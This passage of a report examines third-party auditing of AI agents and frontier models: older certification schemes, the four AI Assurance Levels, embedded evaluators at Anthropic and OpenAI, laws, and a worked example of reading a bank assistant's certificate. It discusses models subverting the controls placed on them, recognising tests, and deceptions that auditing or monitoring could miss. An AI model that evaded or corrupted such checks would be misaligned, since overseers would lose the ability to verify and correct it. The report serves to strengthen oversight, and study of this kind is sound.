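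None of this shows whether the audits have reduced discrimination. Wright and colleagues argue that researchers can't know, because the law's design keeps them from seeing which employers use the tools or what happened to the unpublished audits. The city has ordered a study of the wider effects of algorithmic and hiring tools on employees (New York City Council, *Local Law No. 25*, 2026).

### The missing comparison for AI agents

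None of these studies compares incidents or insurance claims between certified and uncertified AI agents, so it is plausible but unproven that certified agents fail less often. AIUC and its partner insurer can count claims on the agents they cover, but they would also need figures for similar uncertified agents to make the comparison.

A study of serious incidents would have to be large. Suppose 5% of uncertified agents have a serious incident in a given year and 2.5% of certified agents do. Researchers would need to follow about 900 agents in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 1% and 0.5%, they would need about 4,700 in each group.

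Scope failures would be much easier to study. Many customer-service agents are open to the public, so researchers could send the same varied out-of-scope questions to 50 certified agents and 50 uncertified ones, much as SiteAdvisor tested websites. They would have to match the agents by task, because a clinic's assistant should answer questions that a bank's should refuse. The comparison would show whether the certificate predicts robustness. To test whether certification improves robustness, AIUC could choose at random which applicants go first, and researchers could compare them with those still waiting.

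### Features of the schemes that did better

The more successful schemes put some decisions outside the control of the organisation being examined. Workplaces were selected for inspection by lottery, and in the Gujarat experiment the regulator stopped polluting plants from choosing their own auditors. In New York, by contrast, an employer could exempt itself by deciding that its software wasn't covered.

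Certifiers differ in how closely they check what organisations do. Edelman reports that BBBOnLine evaluated its applicants in detail, while TRUSTe tended to rely on applicants' own descriptions. In New York, state auditors found far more possible violations than the city did at the same companies, so the same rules can produce very different results depending on who checks.

For an audit to reduce failures, a bad result must also have consequences. Workplace inspectors can enforce safety law, whereas TRUSTe almost never removed a member, and New York's law lets an employer publish a poor ratio and carry on as before. It also helps to have an outcome measure that doesn't depend on the audit. Levine and colleagues could detect an improvement because workers file injury claims whether or not an inspector visits.

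These are only a few schemes in very different fields, and several of the features tend to occur together, so it's hard to say which matters most. Strictness also limits how many organisations a scheme can certify. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy certificates and had a backlog of applicants, and it later closed the programme to new applicants. Its less demanding seal had about 50,000 members, who were somewhat less trustworthy.

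AIUC-1 has some of these features. Its testers try to make the agent misbehave, which is closer to SiteAdvisor's method than to TRUSTe's, and AIUC can refuse a certificate. But vendors choose whether to apply and which agent to submit, as TRUSTe's members did, and buyers have no independent record of how certified agents behave afterwards.

AI audits differ from these older schemes in ways that both help and hurt. Anyone can put thousands of questions to a chatbot in an afternoon, so outsiders could expose a lenient certifier much sooner than they could in factories or finance. But an AI agent can change completely in a week, while a machine guard that an inspector orders usually stays on the machine. People also try to trick AI agents, which isn't a problem with machine guards. Cyber Essentials is the closest match here because its certified organisations also face attackers looking for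 ways around their defences, but its encouraging claims data come from a small group that chose to take part.

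## What would make an audit justify more confidence?

Most of the weaknesses described so far have a partial remedy, and the bank could write several of these remedies into its next contract.

| Weakness | Remedy | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Too few tests, or many near-copies | Varied questions, with exact counts of tests, templates and failures | Requests unlike any in the test set |
| Tests only for known failures | Disguised tests and an open-ended search by skilled testers | Failures the testers don't think of |
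| The agent changes after the test | Retests after changes, and monitoring in use | Failures nobody has turned into a metric |
| The model may recognise a test | Questions from real conversations, and access to the model's internals | Recognition that leaves no trace researchers can read |
| The vendor picks and pays the assessor | Random assignment, central payment and repeat checks by a second assessor | Dependence on the vendor for access |
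| Nobody has to act on the findings | Deadlines for repairs, then a retest | Repairs that fix only the reported cases |

An assessor who can only chat with an agent can write better questions, but the answers won't reveal how the developer trained the model or whether the developer's staff follow their own release rules. Several recent proposals therefore focus on how much the assessor is allowed to see.

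### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies that develop frontier models. At higher levels, auditors verify more of the company's claims themselves instead of taking its word. One such claim might be that the developer of the model behind the bank's assistant never releases a model that has failed its safety tests.

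An AAL-1 audit, which gives limited assurance, takes a few weeks to a few months. A single organisation or small team sends requests to several versions of the model, reads its written reasoning and can switch its safety filters on and off. The team also sees some internal documents and interviews a few key staff. The audit can detect dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, basic failures of the safeguards, and obvious gaps between the company's policies and its documentation. But it can't detect abilities that take skill to draw out, staff who ignore the documented procedure, undisclosed systems or deliberate concealment. The auditor would mostly have to accept the developer's written statement on the release claim.

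AAL-2, or moderate assurance, takes months at least. Accredited auditors get partial access to the model's internals, samples of training and test logs, and records of decisions and past incidents, and they interview staff in several departments. They rerun some of the company's tests and check that the model on sale is the one they examined. They could confirm that the company followed its release rule for a particular model. AAL-2 can expose negligence, cherry-picked results and differences between policy and practice in the areas examined. It can miss problems outside the sample, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud. The auditors must meet stricter independence rules, such as a waiting period before moving between the company and the audit firm.

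AAL-3 provides high assurance through a multi-year engagement. Several accredited auditors have full access to the models and may examine any system or decision, and the developer may not fund them. They watch releases as they happen, so the developer would struggle to make a secret exception to its rule. They should catch most concealment and any major undisclosed training run. They could still miss a deception that corrupts the monitoring, involves several parties, or relies on compromised hardware.

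AAL-4, very high assurance, is meant to remain reliable even if the company is trying to cheat. Several independent teams inspect sites without warning, and tamper-evident logs and hardware checks show what the company's computers have run. Governments would probably have to take part. Brundage and colleagues envision uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China. Even AAL-4 could miss an entirely new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography.

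Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. AAL-1 matches the best current practice, assessors have already piloted it, and it provides meaningful evidence beyond a company's self-assessment. As of January 2026, they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible.

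The main argument for AAL-1 is therefore that companies can do it now. A developer that wanted to hide something could pass, by the proposal's own account. Some of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and AIUC, so they have an interest in more auditing. But the paper is unusually frank about what each level would miss, and a buyer could reasonably demand the same frankness from any assessor.

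An AAL-2 audit would be excessive for the bank's assistant, but a cheaper idea from the same paper would help. Auditors should attach explicit validity conditions to each finding, so that the assistant's certificate could lapse as soon as the vendor changes the model. This is similar to ETSI's living certificate.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with ongoing access inside a developer, close to an employee's. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to admitting such evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. The two companies have since acted quite differently.

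Anthropic announced its first arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may challenge these publicly without revealing what they cover. METR also intends to describe the limits of its access in its report, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

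Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic plans an intermediate arrangement in which evaluators would see more and could publish without approval, subject to redactions they could dispute.

Anthropic also named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for this work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture's arrangement conflicts with that principle, whatever the quality of its work.

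Six people from Apollo Research are to spend four months at OpenAI under its November agreements with four outside organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the controls on itself or its successors. They are whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. According to UA.News, the team can question intermediate versions of a model and study training data, the model's reasoning and the rewards it received.

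The other three organisations have separate tasks. ITPro reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings.

Critics doubt that this amounts to the "employee-like access" Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with staff who are not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other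 employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

By early December, OpenAI and Apollo disagreed publicly about the terms. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the evaluation's scope as only one part of a model's training, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the access, which covered the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side publicly identified a request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Nightingale expects Apollo will probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

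A report of that kind would still be useful, provided readers don't mistake it for a pass. Apollo's agreement lets it explain publicly what limited its work. METR and Redwood Research had less freedom in their summer pilot at OpenAI, where they could not independently disclose what the company had redacted, according to CNA. The right to explain gaps prevents a company from quietly presenting something auditors couldn't check as something they checked and found no problems with.

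Embedded evaluators can see what a model does before release. Access to the model's internals, which Apollo Research recommends, may help them detect evaluation awareness. But the developer still chooses its evaluators, and none of these teams will test how the bank's assistant responds to a question about ibuprofen. They study the underlying model and the company that trains it, not the instructions and tools that the bank's vendor adds.

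### From access to evidence

*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), from the American think tank Brookings, starts from companies' promises of access and examines how to make the results useful. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows why the difference between access and evidence matters. The three outside researchers had six days on site and more than 70,000 messages and files to read. Even if they had divided the material between them and spent ten seconds on each item, skimming it all would have taken more than eight full working days.

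The assessors therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had much worse judgement than people, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). One of the assessors, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The investigation still established a lot that OpenAI's public statements alone could not. But access to a record is only useful if an assessor has the time and tools to read it properly.

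A specific claim to test can help assessors get useful evidence from their access to a system. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's stated safety claims and report the results publicly. For the bank's assistant, "stays within its intended scope" is too vague to test this way, but an assessor could disprove "answers no more than 0.1% of out-of-scope requests from customers."

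The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier model developers, distinguishes three uses of outside assessment. Assessors can confirm the developer's own work, for instance by rerunning its tests. They can check the developer's conclusion using different methods. Or they can supply expertise or staff that the developer lacks, which is more like consultancy and gives a buyer less independent evidence. A certificate should therefore indicate which of these the assessor did.

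According to the Forum, rerunning a test often uncovers mistakes in the original, biased scoring, or results that depend on small changes in wording. Reviewing documents takes less effort but shows only how a company intended its safeguards to work.

The Forum holds that outside assessment complements internal safety work but can't replace it. This suits its members, who would rather not hand control of their safety decisions to outsiders, but the argument is sound. The vendor's engineers know the assistant better than any visitor and can test an edited instruction before it reaches customers. An outsider can check whether those tests are any good and whether anyone ignores the results. The bank needs both, so a vendor that tests only when the assessor visits is a poor choice even if it passes.

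*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, focuses more on badly designed assessment. It warns that assessors could overlook the most consequential sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or do more to protect AI companies than the public. A useful assessment therefore has to cover the risks that matter, including those to people who never signed the contract, and must not help the company avoid responsibility. A bank's certificate could fail on all of these counts if the assessor tested for political opinions but not unauthorised transfers, and the bank then used the certificate to dismiss a complaint from a customer who had lost money.

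### What laws and the White House accord require

Most of the arrangements described so far are private contracts, so the audited company helps write the terms. A law could specify who picks the auditor, how often audits happen, what the public may read and what happens after a failure. Existing rules and proposals specify only some of these things.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models sets out how their developers can comply with the AI Act. Under one commitment, a company that signs the code must make its board, or an equivalent body, responsible for assurance about how the company manages systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025), the company must document who does the assessment and report the results to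 that body. This commitment lets the company use its own staff, an outside firm or both. Reporting to the board is useful for governance but doesn't help a bank that is choosing a supplier.

A separate part of the code calls for qualified outside evaluators, appointed by the company, to test models with systemic risk. It makes exceptions if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the company has searched for suitable evaluators and can't find any. The AI Act itself allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for developers that neglect their legal duties.

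Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits starting in 2028. Models change much more often than once a year, so annual audits would be better for checking a developer's procedures than whether its latest model stays in scope.

California legislators have considered rules for the auditors as well. An early version of SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify developers, and would have given certified developers some legal protection. This closely resembles Freedman's plan for licensed verifiers, and Scholl's objection applies here too, since developers could look for the most lenient certifier. An early version of AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register would help the bank check an assessor's credentials, but not the quality of a particular test.

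The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is weaker than any of these. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes it as a pledge by its signatories to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. The companies still choose who evaluates them and largely control what becomes public. The accord is voluntary, and NDTV Profit reported in September that it is legally unenforceable. It may still have had some effect, because OpenAI cited it when announcing its four evaluators.

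None of these arrangements guarantees a buyer that the problems an audit finds will be fixed and the fixes verified. The Belfer Center study found no documented company response to 86% of the significant risks that outside evaluators had reported, so requiring companies to respond publicly and submit to a retest might do more good than another round of tests.

### Secrecy, delay and the shortage of assessors

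Besides the assessor's fee, stricter audits raise concerns about confidentiality. Developers worry that outsiders will leak trade secrets, and information about how a company trains its models can be both valuable to competitors and relevant to safety. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that assessors also have secrets to protect, such as unpublished test questions.

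As a compromise, Apollo Research suggests that an assessor study the sensitive material and publish only its conclusion. Readers must trust the assessor's judgement without seeing the evidence, so the assessor's independence matters even more. Ordinary audits of agents can avoid much of this problem. For example, the bank's vendor can publish how many disguised questions its assistant answered without publishing the disguises.

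Audits also take time. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that major frontier models appeared about every 110 days, so an AAL-2 audit that takes four months would still be running when the next model arrived. Waiting for every audit to finish could delay improvements. If the bank's vendor finds that its medical filter has stopped working, customers are better off if it repairs the filter today and has an outsider test it next week.

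Gomez and colleagues judge that findings about a model's behaviour go out of date fastest and cost the most to obtain, while findings about governance last longest and cost the least. They place findings about logging, access controls and other surrounding systems in between.

Too few people can do the most difficult assessments. The Frontier Model Forum notes that few organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely, and METR is now working at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Stricter independence rules would exclude some of the firms that have the necessary skills. If a law suddenly required hundreds of deep audits, inexperienced assessors might do many of them, and their certificates would look the same as those from experienced assessors. Brundage and colleagues propose accreditation and a body that audits the auditors, but both will also need experts.

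The shortage of specialists is much less serious for customer-service agents. A bank could train its own staff to test whether its assistant discusses medicines, because the work takes carefully written questions, patient marking of the answers and some knowledge of statistics. Specialists would be better employed testing frontier models and agents that can cause irreversible harm.

### Reading a certificate for the bank's assistant

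In this fictional example, the bank receives a certificate in June for the assistant it wants to buy. The front page reads "5,000 simulations, no unresolved failures". The bank asks for the assessor's report, which contains the details below. All the figures are invented.

| Item | What the report contains | What the bank may conclude | Without this item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Model, instructions and documents as of 2 March; refund tool off | The results cover answers but not refunds | The bank may be buying a different agent from the one tested |
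| Type of test | 1,200 tests of scope, including 200 ordinary banking questions | 1,000 tests could have exposed an out-of-scope answer | The bank might count all 5,000 |
| Number of distinct questions | 250 templates with four variants each; correlation of 0.5 within a template | The 1,000 tests are worth about 400 independent ones | The tests could be a few questions repeated many times |
| Disguise | 800 direct tests and 200 disguised ones | Each kind has its own upper bound | Good results on direct tests could conceal poor ones on disguised tests |
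| Grading | A language model that caught 90% of known direct failures and 60% of known disguised ones | The bounds have to rise to allow for missed failures | A clean result might only mean that the grader was lax |
| Failures | Six disguised questions answered; after a repair, no failures on a full set of new questions, and 196 of 200 banking questions accepted | The repair seems to have worked without making the assistant useless | An agent that had failed and one that never had would look the same |
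| Changes since | New model on 20 May; the vendor then sent it 300 varied direct requests, with no failures | The March results no longer describe the live agent | The bank would rely on an outdated result |

The bank will tolerate a failure rate of 0.1%, or about ten stray answers among its roughly 10,000 out-of-scope requests a month. Someone who applied the rule of three to the 5,000 simulations on the front page would get an upper bound of 0.06%, or six stray answers a month, and conclude that the assistant meets the bank's limit.

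The report leads to a very different figure. With four variants per template and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, so the 800 direct tests are worth about 320 independent ones and the 200 disguised tests about 80. Allowing for the failures the grader misses, the upper bounds after the repair are

- direct: 3 / (0.9 × 320) ≈ 1.04%
- disguised: 3 / (0.6 × 80) = 6.25%

If 5% of customers' out-of-scope requests are disguised, the bounds put the maximum at 99 stray answers a month to direct requests and 31 to disguised ones, or 130 in all. Each bound holds with 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90% confidence. The true number could still be below ten, but the audit isn't enough to establish that.

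Before the repair, the grader caught the assistant answering six of the 200 disguised questions. The grader catches only 60% of such failures, so it probably missed about four more, which suggests a failure rate of around 5% on disguised requests. The bank should ask what the vendor changed, because a better filter is more reassuring than a blocklist of the phrases that got through.

All these bounds apply to the assistant before its model changed in May. If the 300 requests in the vendor's later check were independent and graded without error, that check rules out failure rates above about 1% on direct requests. It provides no evidence about disguised requests, and no independent party has confirmed its result.

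The bank can reasonably conclude that the vendor tests its agent, discloses failures and repairs them, but not that the current assistant meets the 0.1% limit, resists disguised questions or handles refunds safely. If the vendor had withheld the report, the bank could conclude only that someone had tested some version of the agent and was satisfied with the results.

The bank can collect much of the missing evidence itself. It could take 3,000 varied out-of-scope questions from messages that customers have sent to its human staff, put them to the assistant in the configuration the bank plans to use, and have people mark the answers. At a minute each, the marking would take about 50 hours. If the markers found no failures and missed none, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.1%. The sample would contain plain and disguised questions in roughly the proportions that customers send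 them, although customers may write differently to a machine. An engineer should also check that the payment system itself rejects any refund above £50.
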